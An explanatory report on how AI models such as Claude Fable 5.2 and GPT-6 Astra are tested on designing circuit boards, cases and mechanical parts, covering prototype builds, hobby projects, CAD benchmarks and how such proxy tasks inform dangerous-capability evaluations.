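# Testing AI models on making real physical objects, and what the results mean for dangerous fabrication

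## The stages of making an object and what counts as end-to-end help

Making a physical object involves deciding what it must do, drawing it in enough detail for a workshop to produce it, buying the parts, building it and testing whether it works. For decades software helped mostly with the drawing. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do part of nearly every step, and companies, universities and hobbyists have reported working objects that a model designed. The significance of each report depends on which steps the model, rather than a person, carried out.

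A language model can do this work because so much of a design is text. In *How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design and Manufacturing?*, Makatura, Foshey and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on five phases of the process, from generating a design to searching for the best-performing version of it. They observed that a shape, a set of manufacturing instructions and a measure of performance can each be written as a compact program, so every phase becomes a translation from one formal language into another. GPT-4 was weak at this. It struggled with spatial reasoning and with several requests at once, and it introduced new errors when it revised its earlier designs. These results are for a 2023 model. All five phases also take place on a computer, so an account that includes physically making the object needs a few more.

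### One sensor, seven stages

One example is a small greenhouse sensor that measures temperature and humidity, sends the readings to a phone, and sits in a printed plastic case.

The first stage is specification, which turns a sentence or two from the person who wants the sensor into a list of requirements covering range and accuracy, battery life, size, radio link and cost. The typical failure is a requirement that nobody wrote down. In *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2*, Svensson (2026), a hobbyist, describes asking Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, for a synthesizer module, ideally about six centimetres wide, with a display, a filter and a reverb. The prompt did not mention leaving room for fingers between the knobs. The module worked, but its knobs were so close together that Svensson called the ergonomics terrible.

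Design turns the requirements into files, and the sensor needs three sets of them, for the circuit, the firmware and the case. The circuit begins as a schematic, a diagram of which pin connects to which, and becomes a layout for a printed circuit board (PCB), which holds the electronic components and the copper tracks connecting them. The firmware is a program that reads the sensing element and controls the radio from the sensor's microcontroller, a small computer on one chip. The designer defines the shape of the case in computer-aided design (CAD) software. Each design can be sound by itself and still not work with the others. As menow.fr's *Claude a conçu trois appareils électroniques* points out, a socket that does not line up with the opening in its case can make the whole assembly useless.

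CAD shapes come in two kinds of file, and the difference affects which machines can make the part. A mesh, usually an STL file, approximates the surface with flat triangles, so a round screw hole becomes a polygon. An exact-surface file, usually in the STEP format, stores the surfaces themselves, including the hole's centre and radius. If the polygon's *n* corners lie on a circle of radius *r*, its sides fall short of the circle by up to *r*(1 − cos(π/*n*)). With 24 corners, the gap is 0.013 mm for a hole of 1.5 mm radius, which is too small to notice, and 0.26 mm for a round lid of 30 mm radius. Kimmel, Rehman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put the usual tolerance in milling and similar processes (the permissible deviation from the intended dimension) at around 0.005 inches, or 0.13 mm.

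Using more triangles reduces the error, but the file still contains no hole that a designer could select and widen. A mesh also has to be watertight, with every edge belonging to exactly two faces, and that condition is easy to break. Kimmel and colleagues took about 35,000 parts designed by people and rebuilt them as meshes using a neural radiance field, a representation of a 3D object that a network learns from images. Even with perfect inputs and no noise, about half the meshes had faulty edges. Language models can avoid the problem by writing geometry as code. *STEP-LLM* (2026) describes two common routes, a sequence of modelling commands (sketch this outline, extrude it) and a script that CAD software runs. It adds a third, in which the model writes the STEP file directly.

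Process planning turns a finished design and a chosen process into instructions for the machine. 3D printing builds a part up in layers, so software slices the sensor's case into layers and computes a path for the nozzle. CNC machining cuts a part from solid stock with a computer-controlled mill or lathe, so the planner must pick the cutters, decide how to hold the block and put the cuts in order. The board manufacturer needs a file for each copper layer and a list of holes. A plan can fail because the chosen process cannot make the shape. For example, a round milling cutter cannot leave a sharp corner inside a pocket. Design for manufacture means shaping the design so that the chosen process can make it reliably, in this case by rounding the corner before machining starts.

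Many fabrication rules are unwritten. The venture capital firm a16z describes circuit-board fabrication as a trade of thousands of informal rules and "shop-specific quirks". It has invested in Diode Computers, a circuit-board company that sells a remedy for this problem, so the number may be inflated. Still, the problem is a familiar one. It involves tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, like knowing from the sound of a cut that the tool is about to break.

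Buying parts starts with a parts list and ends with the components in hand. A part may be out of stock, come in a package that does not fit the board, or be the wrong part. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Fable 5 progetta una PCB* describes a Reddit user who had an earlier Claude model design a board for a small e-ink display, and lists wrong components among the most frequent errors. In the synthesizer project, Claude chose parts that had to be ordered from four vendors. Svensson measured them on arrival because the documentation left out some details, and the measurements led to a small revision of the design before any board was made. The stages therefore do not run strictly in order.

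Fabrication turns files and raw material into a bare circuit board and an empty case. Few people make their own circuit boards. Svensson uploaded the files to a commercial manufacturer and received the boards about a week later. The sensor's case is more likely to be 3D-printed at home, where damp plastic or a first layer that does not stick will ruin a print even if the file is perfect.

During assembly, someone solders the components, loads the firmware and closes the case. Solder can bridge two pins, and a component can go on backwards. Svensson found Claude's step-by-step guide for the synthesizer easy to follow.

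In the testing and revision stage, the maker measures how the assembled sensor performs and lists what to change. The sensor might switch on but read two degrees too warm because the radio chip heats the air inside the case. Fixing this requires a new layout with the sensing element further from the chip, a second order of boards, and more soldering. The tester can also break things. Svensson burned out a resistor by using a multimeter on the wrong setting and had to repair the damage.

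How much testing is enough depends on what the object is for. menow.fr separates three questions: whether the files describe a device that someone could build, whether the built copy works, and whether a product could go on sale and last. A greenhouse owner with one sensor needs to answer only the first two. Hackaday's *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (2026) describes a much higher standard for production circuit boards, with validation by several independent engineers and stringent tests before a production run.

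### What "the AI made it" can mean

Suppose four neighbours each own such a sensor, and each says that an AI made it. The first asked a chatbot which sensing element tolerates damp air and did the rest alone, so the model only answered questions. The model produced the second neighbour's design files, which covered the schematic, layout, case and firmware. The third cannot read a schematic and followed the model's step-by-step soldering instructions, so the model directed human hands. The fourth connected the model to a printer and a test bench and let it operate the machines. All four claims are true as people ordinarily talk, but the share of the skill that came from the model ranges from very little to nearly all.

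Published claims vary in the same way. SlashGear's *This AI Designed An 843-Part Computer* describes a Linux computer from the company Quilter that started on the first attempt. A human engineer drew the schematic, and people chose every component and set the electrical, physical and manufacturing constraints. Quilter's software then placed the components and routed the tracks, and engineers spent 38.5 hours cleaning up. Quilter compares that with 428 hours quoted for a similar build without AI. Even if the company's figures are accurate, the software did only one part of the design stage, the laborious one. OpenAI claims that its GPT-6 Astra model can design complete circuit boards, but the model also starts from a schematic that someone provides, and Hackaday calls going from that schematic to a routed board one step of many.

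When a model guides a person through making an object, the person does the looking and handling, and the model's only information about the work comes from what the person reports. SoylentNews ran a story about Samuel Beek, an Amsterdam tinkerer who built an electric door opener from ChatGPT's wiring instructions and blew every fuse in his house. Beek admits that he is not a hardware person, and he had no way to spot the bad advice. He later built Schematik, an assistant program that suggests parts for a project, links to shops that sell them and guides the user through assembly.

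Machine operation is the newest of these roles. In August 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had released a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a framework for connecting AI models to laboratory and factory equipment. Elektroniktidningen's *Claude kodade spel i TI:s kort* describes a small-scale example. At a trade fair, Claude worked inside Texas Instruments' development software, where it configured a microcontroller board, wrote a simple game for it and debugged the game repeatedly until it ran, though it still had bugs. A visitor had to nudge the joystick to calibrate it. An agent is a model that works this way, taking many steps, using software tools or machines and reacting to what they return. Agents also produce design files, so calling a model an agent does not specify which role it played.

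A model can play more than one of these roles in a single project. For the synthesizer, Claude assessed whether the idea was feasible, produced the files and directed Svensson's soldering. It did not operate any machine that made or measured anything.

### What a claim of end-to-end help has to disclose

End-to-end help is help with every stage from a short request to a working object, with people contributing only what the test report states. People may still do the soldering, for example, if the report says so. Looser uses are common. Rutgers School of Engineering presents Impromptu as an "end-to-end, prompt-to-hardware" platform for prototyping circuits. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) is about three devices that engineers at Diode Computers built and tested. Diode Computers advertises boards "designed and manufactured with AI" and sells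 two services under that line, one in which the customer designs the board with an AI agent and another in which the company's own engineers design it.

A reader can judge a claim of end-to-end help only if the people making it disclose five things:

- the prompt, including any files that came with it and every later message;
- the human corrections, whether someone edited a file or told the model what was wrong;
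- who ordered the parts and the fabrication;
- who built the object;
- who tested it, and for what.

The list should include later messages, even ones that look trivial, because they show how much engineering help the model received. Diario TI's *Claude pasa del código al hardware* reports that the engineers in the Anthropic and Diode project mostly typed things like "continue" or an instruction to tidy the schematic. "Continue" contributes almost no engineering, while a correction such as "you have chosen the wrong regulator" contributes a good deal.

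Three of the builds look quite different once the answers stand next to each other.

| Build | What people supplied | What people corrected | Who bought and built | Who tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesizer module (Svensson) | A one-paragraph request, then some back and forth | Measurements of the parts, which led to a small board revision | Svensson ordered and soldered; a manufacturer made the boards | Svensson |
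| E-ink board (TecnoAndroid) | A detailed request that named the microcontroller and the display | No edits by hand, but repeated requests for corrections | The user ordered five boards, already assembled | The user |
| Linux computer (SlashGear) | Schematic, all components, all constraints | 38.5 hours of clean-up | A conventional fabrication and assembly process | Quilter's team |

Corrections are the hardest item to report well, as the e-ink board shows. Its maker ruled out making manual changes or personally checking the board, and the model had to solve every problem that came up before production. Yet TecnoAndroid concludes that only someone who already understands electronic design could have steered the project, because that person has to notice when the model picks a wrong component. If so, the maker's expertise still shaped the board through messages to the model, and a log of those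 messages would show how much. The cost is also worth reporting. The maker spent about 390 euros on the model and 130 on the five boards.

### Why harmless builds interest people who study misuse

A model's ability to do a task does not show how much it helps a person. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Measuring it requires a baseline, which is the human or human-and-AI performance that a model's result is compared with. Svensson gives a rough baseline from memory, which is that simpler boards had taken Svensson several evenings. Claude worked on the synthesizer, including its firmware, for about thirty minutes. This suggests a large time saving for someone who had designed boards before, but it is weak evidence of how much Claude would help someone who never has, and such people matter most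 for questions of misuse.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could contribute to serious harm, and developers or governments use the results to decide on safeguards or release. Evaluators don't want to have a model build a weapon, so they look for a proxy task, a harmless task that needs some of the same skills. Building a greenhouse sensor is a candidate because choosing parts, fitting a circuit into a case, planning a cut and finding out why the first copy failed are general skills. If a lack of these skills is holding back a would-be weapon maker, a model that supplies them removes an obstacle, even if it never states a dangerous fact. The concern is greater for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. Success with a sensor is still limited evidence that a model could help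 build a weapon, because a sensor needs no restricted material, its maker can ask for help openly, and a failed prototype can be replaced in about a week for a few euros.

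## Electronic devices designed by a model and built by people

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published an account of three electronic devices that Claude Fable 5.2 designed and Diode Computers built: a speakerphone, a home voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. Anthropic says the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry. This claim covers only the circuits, so people may still have changed the firmware or the cases.

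The two companies had started with much smaller jobs. In 2025 they began training Claude on tasks such as reading a chip's datasheet, the manufacturer's technical description, and working out which other parts the chip needs to run. The result is a reference design, a small circuit around one chip that an engineer can copy into a larger board. Anthropic's *Making Claude a better electrical engineer* reports that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got measurably better at writing reference designs in Zener, a language for describing circuit boards as code. According to menow.fr, the models at that time misread datasheets and technical diagrams and had trouble with the design software. They also could not reliably lay out a whole board. Nasheed Ur Rehman writes on Diode's blog that the designs had to become hardware that Diode's customers "plug into test stands, planes and robots", because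 the companies wanted more than a demo.

### What Claude did and what the engineers did

The team gave Claude a short prompt for each device, stating its type and main requirements. For the speakerphone, the team asked for a disc that plugs into a computer over USB-C and has microphones, a speaker, Bluetooth and an antenna built into the board. Claude wrote the rest of the specification. Diario TI reports that Claude then drew the schematics, placed the components, routed the copper tracks between them, designed a case for 3D printing, wrote the firmware and prepared the parts list. Anthropic says each board was ready to manufacture in less than a day.

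Claude also ran the manufacturing checks, in which software lists every place where the layout breaks the factory's limits, such as the smallest gap it can leave between two tracks. Claude picked out the real faults itself, which takes some judgement because many of the warnings are harmless, such as a printed label that overlaps a hole. Diode then made all three boards directly from Claude's files with no rounds of adjustment, and Anthropic says this surprised Diode's team.

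The engineers at Diode did all the physical work. They assembled the boards, ran the firmware under Claude's direction and tested the finished prototypes. Claude had no connection to the test equipment or to the machines that make and assemble boards. Diario TI reports that the engineers gave Claude nudges such as "continue" and occasionally asked it a specific question. If an experienced engineer asks "is that capacitor close enough to the chip?", the question may draw the model's attention to a mistake even though it isn't an instruction.

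### Why placement and routing are geometric problems

A schematic contains no distances, so the layout has to add them. Each component needs a position and a rotation, and each connection needs a copper path. Components cannot overlap, the USB socket has to sit at the edge of the board and face outwards, and the antenna needs clear space around it.

A correctly designed circuit can still fail if its parts are too far apart. Many chips need small capacitors right beside their power pins, because a chip draws current in short bursts and a nearby capacitor can supply it faster than the main power supply can. If the designer puts the capacitor several centimetres away, the schematic stays the same but the chip may malfunction. Anthropic says earlier Claude models placed supporting parts too far from the chips that needed them and oriented connectors badly.

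Routing is difficult because two tracks on the same copper layer cannot cross without causing a short circuit. Whether tracks need to cross depends on the order of the pins. Suppose signals A, B, C and D leave one chip in that order from top to bottom, and the facing chip has its pins in the order B, A, D, C. Tracks that run directly between the chips must cross at least once for every pair of signals whose order is reversed. Here those pairs are A with B and C with D, so there are two crossings. If the order of *n* signals is completely reversed, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crossings, or 28 for eight signals. The designer can avoid a crossing by sending a track around the outside, or by moving it to another layer through a via, a small copper-lined hole. Both take up space, and vias can also degrade fast signals.

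Routing software usually handles one connection at a time. In the textbook method, the program divides the board into a grid, searches outward from the starting pin one square at a time until it reaches the target, and then traces the shortest free path back. Each finished track is an obstacle for later ones, so poor placement or a poor routing order can leave a pin with no free path. The program then has to remove some tracks and try again. Hackaday notes that most automatic routers work only under strictly controlled conditions, and asks whether GPT-6 Astra's circuit boards are a "nifty party trick" of the same kind.

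These blockages can leave a board almost finished but useless. Over the past year, Diode's work with earlier models produced many boards that were 95% complete but unusable. If that figure counts connections, a board that needs 200 would be missing ten, and a single missing power connection can stop a device from working. The last ten are also likely to be the hardest, because the other tracks have already taken the space. Making room for them may mean moving components and redoing a large share of the 190 finished connections. According to Anthropic, the earlier models rarely reviewed their own work, even when the placement of components clearly left no way to finish.

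### How Fable 5.2 revised its own designs

Some of the speakerphone's tracks had to pass beneath its touch controls. Such controls usually detect a finger by a small change in capacitance, the ability to store electric charge, and nearby copper can interfere with the reading. The new Claude model reassigned signals to different pins on two chips so that the tracks under the controls fitted on one layer without crossing. In the four-signal example, this is like swapping A with B and C with D on one chip, which removes both crossings.

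This swap is possible because many pins on a microcontroller are interchangeable. The schematic then has to change, and the firmware usually does too, so that it uses the new pin for each signal. In a company where three different people draw the circuit, lay out the board and write the firmware, all three would need to agree on the swap, but here Claude was doing all three jobs.

The voice-assistant hub took more trial and error. Claude deleted and rerouted its connections dozens of times before finding an arrangement that worked. The routing tool in KiCad, a widely used program for designing circuit boards, needed track-by-track guidance for a connector with 100 pins, so Claude spent about half an hour writing its own routing algorithm, which could then place each long track in about a second. Diario TI also reports that Fable 5.2 began with the most delicate connections, which carried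 high-speed signals or high currents or were sensitive to electrical noise. This order makes sense because the early tracks get the most direct paths.

Claude also considered how the circuit affected the case. The speakerphone's board could not drop straight into its case because the mute switch hit the wall, so Claude added an assembly step telling the builder to insert the board tilted at about 25 degrees. A flat disc tilted by that much takes up about 9% less width, since cos 25° is roughly 0.91.

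Sound reached the hub's microphone through a duct 25 mm long, and Claude calculated that the duct would resonate near 3.4 kHz, within the range of speech. It proposed a wedge-shaped case, which shortened the duct to about 10 mm and moved the resonance to about 8.9 kHz. A narrow duct that is open at one end and closed by a microphone at the other resonates at about *f* = *c*/(4*L*), where *c* is the speed of sound (343 metres per second) and *L* is the length of the duct. This gives 3.4 kHz for 25 mm, 8.6 kHz for 10 mm and 8.9 kHz for 9.6 mm. Both of Claude's figures are therefore consistent with the formula, but only a measurement on the finished hub could show how much the change improved the recording.

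### PCB Gym

Anthropic supports the claim of better geometric reasoning with PCB Gym, a test Diode developed for its own use. The test gives a model circuit boards without their layouts and grades how well it places the components and routes the connections. Fable 5.2 scored 69%, and Fable 5 scored 25%. Diario TI points out that this comparison skips Fable 5.1, the version immediately before Fable 5.2, so some of the gain may have come with the earlier release.

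PCB Gym tests the stage at which the older boards got stuck. It starts after someone has designed the circuit, so it does not measure whether a model can turn a vague request into a specification, choose suitable parts or write firmware. A score of 69% leaves plenty of room for failure, but it is consistent with the three prototypes whose boards needed no corrections. Those boards may have been easier than the test's boards, or the dozens of attempts at routing the hub may have helped.

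The score warrants some caution because Diode both created the test and helped train Claude on circuit design, so the boards in PCB Gym may resemble the work Claude practised on. Using an internal test reduces the risk that a model has already seen the answers online, but it makes the result hard for outsiders to repeat. Nobody independent has validated the result.

### What the prototypes have not been through

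The prototypes are limited as evidence because there are only three of them and the company that built and tested them has a commercial relationship with Anthropic, which Anthropic discloses. The website menow.fr stresses that this was not an independent trial. Anthropic reports that the speakerphone still works after weeks of use and that the other two devices are also in good condition, but it does not yet know how they will hold up in the longer term.

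Anthropic also says that the devices have not had electrical validation, thermal tests, antenna tuning or certification. Each of these can reveal faults that a user would easily miss:

- Electrical validation checks voltages and signals across the full range of conditions. A board with a marginal power supply may run for weeks and then reset when the speaker is at full volume.
- Thermal tests show whether parts stay within their temperature limits, including in a warm room with the case closed.
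- Antenna tuning corrects for the way plastic, a battery or a hand shifts the frequency at which an antenna works best. A badly tuned Bluetooth antenna may be fine on a desk next to a laptop and fail from across the room.
- Certification establishes that a product meets legal requirements, such as limits on radio interference.

The devices were not designed for mass production. Anthropic plans to study whether Claude can design denser, faster and more complex boards, check them in simulation, and learn from measurements of the finished devices.

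### OpenAI's device and the trouble at the factory

OpenAI had published a similar project six days earlier. Two of its employees, working on the side, used GPT-6 Astra to design a device for talking to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Diario TI's *OpenAI usó GPT-6 Astra para diseñar un dispositivo de hardware* reports that the design took less than a week and a contract manufacturer produced a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

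Astra did about as wide a range of design work as Claude. 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026) lists the steps. Astra developed the device's look, drawing on toys, games and a recent OpenAI collaboration with the company Work Louder. It designed the case and the internal structure that holds the components in place, selected the electronics, and laid out a circuit board to fit the space. It also produced the user interface, the firmware and the software link to Codex. OpenAI wanted to see whether Astra could do all this without people editing its work directly. According to Innovation Post's *Dal disegno al pezzo*, the two employees made no direct edits during the design, but they guided the iterations and checked the results.

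The problems came with manufacturing. Astra had not consistently allowed for the manufacturer's capabilities, tolerances or the details people need to assemble the parts, and the design went through several rounds of revision. News reports differ on when the revisions took place and who made them. Innovation Post says they came before the prototypes, while 凤凰网 says the device still needs them before it is ready for production. Infobae's *OpenAI logra que GPT-6 y Astra diseñen un dispositivo funcional* (2026) says that OpenAI's engineers had to revise the digital files. If the engineers edited the files themselves, the rule against human edits applied to the design but not to its preparation for manufacturing.

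The two projects are too different to show whether Fable 5.2 or Astra is better at designing for manufacture. Diode had been working with Claude on circuit boards since 2025, whereas OpenAI sent its design to an outside manufacturer. The claim that Diode's boards needed no adjustments is also about circuits, while many of OpenAI's difficulties concerned how parts fit together. A fair comparison would give both models the same request and send both designs to the same factory.

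Astra can also make serious electrical errors, such as connections that would short-circuit a real board. In one case from BenchCAD, a test that includes reconstructing the connections on circuit boards, it merged the 3.3-volt supply, the 5-volt supply and ground into a single connection on a board with 101 components, Innovation Post reports.

### Builds by people outside the AI companies

Independent builders have less reason to overstate a model's abilities, and their projects show what happens when the team doesn't include a specialist manufacturer. The best documented of these projects is Svensson's synthesizer module. Svensson had set aside a weekend for repairs, but the module worked the first time it was powered on. The project cost about $200, partly because the manufacturer's minimum order is five boards.

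The synthesizer was also a fairly easy test of circuit design. Svensson says it is not a particularly advanced project, because it relies mostly on a ready-made microcontroller board called the Daisy Seed3. Claude's circuit powers the board, connects the controls and provides the audio outputs. The wavetable sounds come from software, which language models are good at writing. Svensson wonders how Claude would do with an analogue module, which makes its sound with circuitry alone. This would be a harder test, since the designer could not fix a poor sound by editing code.

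The e-ink board shows more clearly how recent the progress is. Before Fable 5 became available, its maker had tried Claude Opus 4.5 and later models without success. The board had to be exactly the size of the display, with two buttons on either side, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller to run it and some spare connections for other devices. TecnoAndroid reports that Fable 5 designed the board and Claude Opus 5 wrote software that worked smoothly with it. The finished device shows a menu with an album, an e-reader, notes and a stopwatch.

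People with less experience use Schematik, the assistant program that Samuel Beek built after his door opener blew his fuses. That failure involved wet and dry connections. A dry contact only opens or closes a circuit, while a wet one also supplies voltage, and confusing them can send power where it should not go. For Schematik, Beek switched from ChatGPT to Claude. One user, Marc Vermeeren, leads branding at a software company and says he has made several devices with it, including an MP3 player and a Tamagotchi-style companion that helps him manage his Claude coding sessions. SoylentNews also reports that the venture capital firm Lightspeed has invested $4.6 million in Schematik, which shows that investors expect demand but is little evidence of how often the devices work.

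The evidence that a working object exists varies a good deal from one project to the next.

| Build | Model | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Speakerphone, voice hub, virtual pet | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic's account, based on building and testing by its partner Diode |
| Device for talking to Codex | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's account of a small batch of prototypes |
| Synthesizer module | Claude Fable 5.2 | Svensson's photographs, demonstration video and public design files |
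| E-ink board | Claude Fable 5, with Opus 5 for the software | The maker's account on Reddit, which TecnoAndroid reports |
| MP3 player and desk companion | Claude, through Schematik | Vermeeren's own description, which SoylentNews reports |

The synthesizer is the easiest of these to check because Svensson's files are public, so anyone could order the same boards and build another. People whose boards failed are less likely to write about them, so a handful of successful hobby projects doesn't show how often attempts succeed.

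### Choosing parts and buying them

A model that designs a circuit also has to find components that someone can buy. For the three prototypes, Claude chose parts that US distributors stocked and checked their availability before Diode built anything. For the synthesizer, it found parts from four vendors because the screen, the control knob's encoder and the Daisy Seed3 each needed a separate order.

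None of these accounts describes a model buying parts by itself. Ordering parts takes little engineering skill, so a model that did it would save the builder some time but wouldn't improve the design. Choosing the parts is harder, and Fable 5.2 did it better on the synthesizer than Fable 5 did on the e-ink board, where it repeatedly chose the wrong components.

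## Designing mechanical parts that work and can be made

Most components of a circuit come from a catalogue, but a case, hinge or lid usually needs a new shape. To design it, an agent writes a program that describes the geometry, runs the program to build a solid model, inspects measurements and rendered pictures of the result, then revises the program and repeats the process.

### One lid through the loop

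Suppose someone has lost the lid of a round storage jar and asks an agent to design a 3D-printed replacement. The outside of the jar's rim is 80.0 mm across. The lid will be a disc 2 mm thick with a skirt, a low wall that fits around the rim. The agent gives the skirt an inner diameter of 80.4 mm so that it slips on, a wall thickness of 2 mm and a depth of 10 mm. The finished lid should be 84.4 mm across and 12 mm tall.

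The agent puts these numbers into a short script, often in CadQuery, a Python library for building CAD models. Running the script exposes coding errors, such as a command that doesn't exist, but not wrong sizes. If the agent enters the lid's 84.4 mm diameter where a command expects a radius, the script still runs and the lid comes out nearly 17 cm across. A picture may not reveal the mistake, because the renderer scales a lid of any size to fill the frame. Checking the bounding box, the smallest box that contains the part, reveals it immediately.

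*Rocketsmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) describes a system named CADSmith that puts one such loop inside another. The inner loop repairs scripts that fail to run. The outer loop compares the part's dimensions and volume with the request and has a second model look at pictures of it. On 100 requests, compared with a single attempt without feedback, CADSmith raised the share of scripts that ran from 95% to 100% and reduced the average gap between the surfaces of the generated and correct parts from 28.37 to 0.74. Nearly all the scripts already ran without feedback, so most of the benefit came from correcting parts that were the wrong size or shape.

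Measuring a part won't reveal a wrong number in the request. If the jar's owner measures the opening (76 mm, say) instead of the outside of the rim, the lid will be 4 mm too small. Every check will pass, because each one compares the lid with the owner's figure.

Tolerances cause subtler problems. Suppose the printer can make the skirt's diameter up to 0.2 mm too large or too small, and the jar's rim varies by up to 0.15 mm. In the worst case, the planned clearance of 0.4 mm could shrink to 0.05 mm, which is likely to stick, or grow to 0.75 mm, which may rattle. If the two errors are independent, they will rarely both be at their limits, so engineers often combine them as √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25 mm, which gives a likely range of 0.15 to 0.65 mm. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (Chandrasekhar, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) includes a tool for both calculations in a library of 33 sets of instructions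 and scripts that an agent can load when needed.

*Ever Seen Claude Use Fusion 360?* (Scheffers, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which Lee Hutchinson connected language models directly to the CAD program Fusion to design a case for a digital clock. Hutchinson is not a mechanical engineer and dislikes Fusion's interface. A Qwen model running on Hutchinson's own hardware mostly completed one request but made mistakes on another, and more powerful Claude models finished the job on a second pass.

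A usable jar lid has to match the requested shape, be printable, and work, which means staying on when someone tips the jar and coming off when someone pulls. Researchers have tested models on all three requirements, mostly in separate tests.

### Matching the requested shape

*BenchCAD* (2026) is the broadest test of shape. Haozhe Zhang, Kaichen Liu and colleagues built it from 17,900 parts in 106 families, such as wing nuts. About half the families take their dimensions from published engineering standards, so the sizes are realistic. In the main task, a model sees four views of a part and must write a CadQuery program that rebuilds it. Another 2,400 items are questions about a part's picture or program, and 748 involve editing an existing program.

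The original version scores a rebuilt part by its overlap with the correct one. Software divides the space into small cubes and computes

overlap = (volume that both parts fill) / (volume that at least one part fills).

A perfect copy scores 100%. This measure is objective and easy to compute, but it gives little weight to small features that the part needs to work. If the agent forgets the clearance and makes the lid's skirt 80.0 mm across on the inside, the lid will jam on the rim, even though its exact overlap with the correct lid is 97%. *CAD-bench*, a test of functional CAD, makes a related criticism of scores based on appearance and rough similarity. Those criteria are much easier for agents to meet than exact dimensions or surfaces that fit together, and the scores can give too much weight to details such as the wall thickness of a gearbox cover.

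In a post about the first BenchCAD results, Haozhe Zhang writes that models got the silhouette roughly right almost every time but left out engineering details such as screw threads and rounded edges. They also reduced draft angles, the slight tapers that let a moulded part slide out of its mould, to zero. The models were weakest at editing, which is a serious problem because most engineering work starts from an existing part. Even the jar's owner will probably want to change the lid after trying the first copy.

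An edit is much easier if the program records how the dimensions depend on each other. When the owner buys a 90 mm jar, changing one number should move both faces of the skirt and widen the disc. Singh and Dubey's *CADEngBench* tests for this in 40 design tasks by changing a design's dimensions and checking whether it still holds together. It also checks that the design compiles, has the right shape and satisfies the relevant physics formulas.

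Scores on BenchCAD have risen quickly. Anthropic reports 83.5% for Claude Fable 5.2 on version 2.1, which tests whether a model can rebuild parts, assemblies and circuit boards from drawings and images. Diario TI relays Anthropic's statement that this is almost double Fable 5.1's score, and notes that no independent party has validated the figure.

BenchCAD scores depend heavily on the version of the test. AnotherWrapper's *BenchCAD (With Tools)* (2026), a third-party ranking, lists Fable 5.1 at 84.3% on what appears to be the original rebuilding task, with tools for checking its work visually. If Fable 5.2 nearly doubled its predecessor's score on version 2.1, Fable 5.1 must have scored a little over 42% on that version. Comparing Fable 5.2's 83.5% with the older 84.3% would therefore wrongly suggest that the new model is slightly worse. BenchCAD's developers have frozen version 1.0 and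 planned version 2.0 around agents that use tools, read error messages and refine a part over several turns. Other tests are changing just as fast. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) is part of a series that began in May 2026 and had released a corrected second version and a third by the end of September.

Older tests were also much easier. Many of their parts are flat outlines that the software extends into solids, and small models with specialised training reach about 92% overlap on these parts. A high score therefore means little without a description of the parts.

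### Making the shape printable

Each layer of a 3D print needs something underneath it. If a wall leans outward at an angle θ from the vertical, each layer of height *h* sticks out beyond the one below by *h* tan θ. For layers 0.2 mm high, this is 0.2 mm at 45° and 0.35 mm at 60°. A typical line of plastic is about 0.4 mm wide, so at 45° half of the outermost line rests on the layer below, while at 60° nearly all of it hangs in the air and may droop. Slicing software can flag these overhangs and add temporary supports, but it doesn't change the part.

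*AgentsCAD* (George, Keefe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does change the design. A fixed rule, not a language model, first flags the steep faces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then recommends remedies, such as sloping an edge or turning the part over. The system tries up to four orientations and keeps the best before a script alters any geometry. Finally, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, inspects pictures of the new part. The jar lid only needs to be turned over. With the skirt pointing down, the printer would have to lay the disc across an 80 mm gap, but when the lid is upside down, the disc lies flat on the printer and the skirt rises from it.

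The hard part was describing the geometry to a language model. The team first gave Claude long lists of raw numbers for the faces, including each one's area, position and direction. The lists left out which faces touched, and features such as pockets and slots depend on that. A flat face next to a cylindrical one, for example, may be the edge of a hole, so a designer would treat it differently from other flat faces. The team therefore added a list of neighbouring faces and, optionally, labels such as "chamfer" or "rectangular pocket" from a separate network trained on 59,665 parts.

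George and colleagues report one test case, a birdhouse, on which the system found the overhangs and proposed physically valid corrections. They describe this as a partial solution. One birdhouse is not enough to show how often the system would succeed on other parts, or whether it would work for milling, where the constraints include whether a cutter can reach the surface. A check based on pictures could also miss a harmful side effect. For example, rounding the inside of the lid's skirt might make it print better but use up the clearance it needs to fit.

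### Getting a mechanism to do its job

Some design tools don't check whether a design would work. With LDraw Nova, an open-source program for designing LEGO models, an agent writes a plan, turns it into a Python program, renders the result and adjusts it. Tom's Hardware's *Open-source tool designs LEGO builds with more than 2,000 real pieces* describes a garden with a five-storey pagoda that Claude Opus 5.5 designed from 2,175 pieces. LDraw Nova handles collisions between bricks but not stability, so the pagoda might fall over if someone built it. Nobody has built any of the tool's designs.

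Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LMBuild*, measured this gap between structure and function. They gave 30 systems, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, the name and a picture of each of 200 objects. The objects range from LEGO toys and furniture to complete products such as a 3D printer and a ventilator. An agent could take components from a pool or create its own, and it had to specify the joints, materials and order of assembly. The scoring covers four levels:

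- structural soundness, which is whether the parts form a stable object without impossible overlaps;
- functional affordance, which is whether the object has the parts and joints that its use requires;
- design quality, which includes appearance and a sensible division into parts;
- physical realisation, which covers materials, assembly and whether the object would operate.

Most of the leading commercial models were nearly perfect on structural soundness and strong on design quality. But every group of systems struggled to include all the functional parts, define joints that moved correctly and produce objects that worked in simulation. For example, a wheelchair with four wheels in the right places is useless if the agent has fixed them rigidly to the frame.

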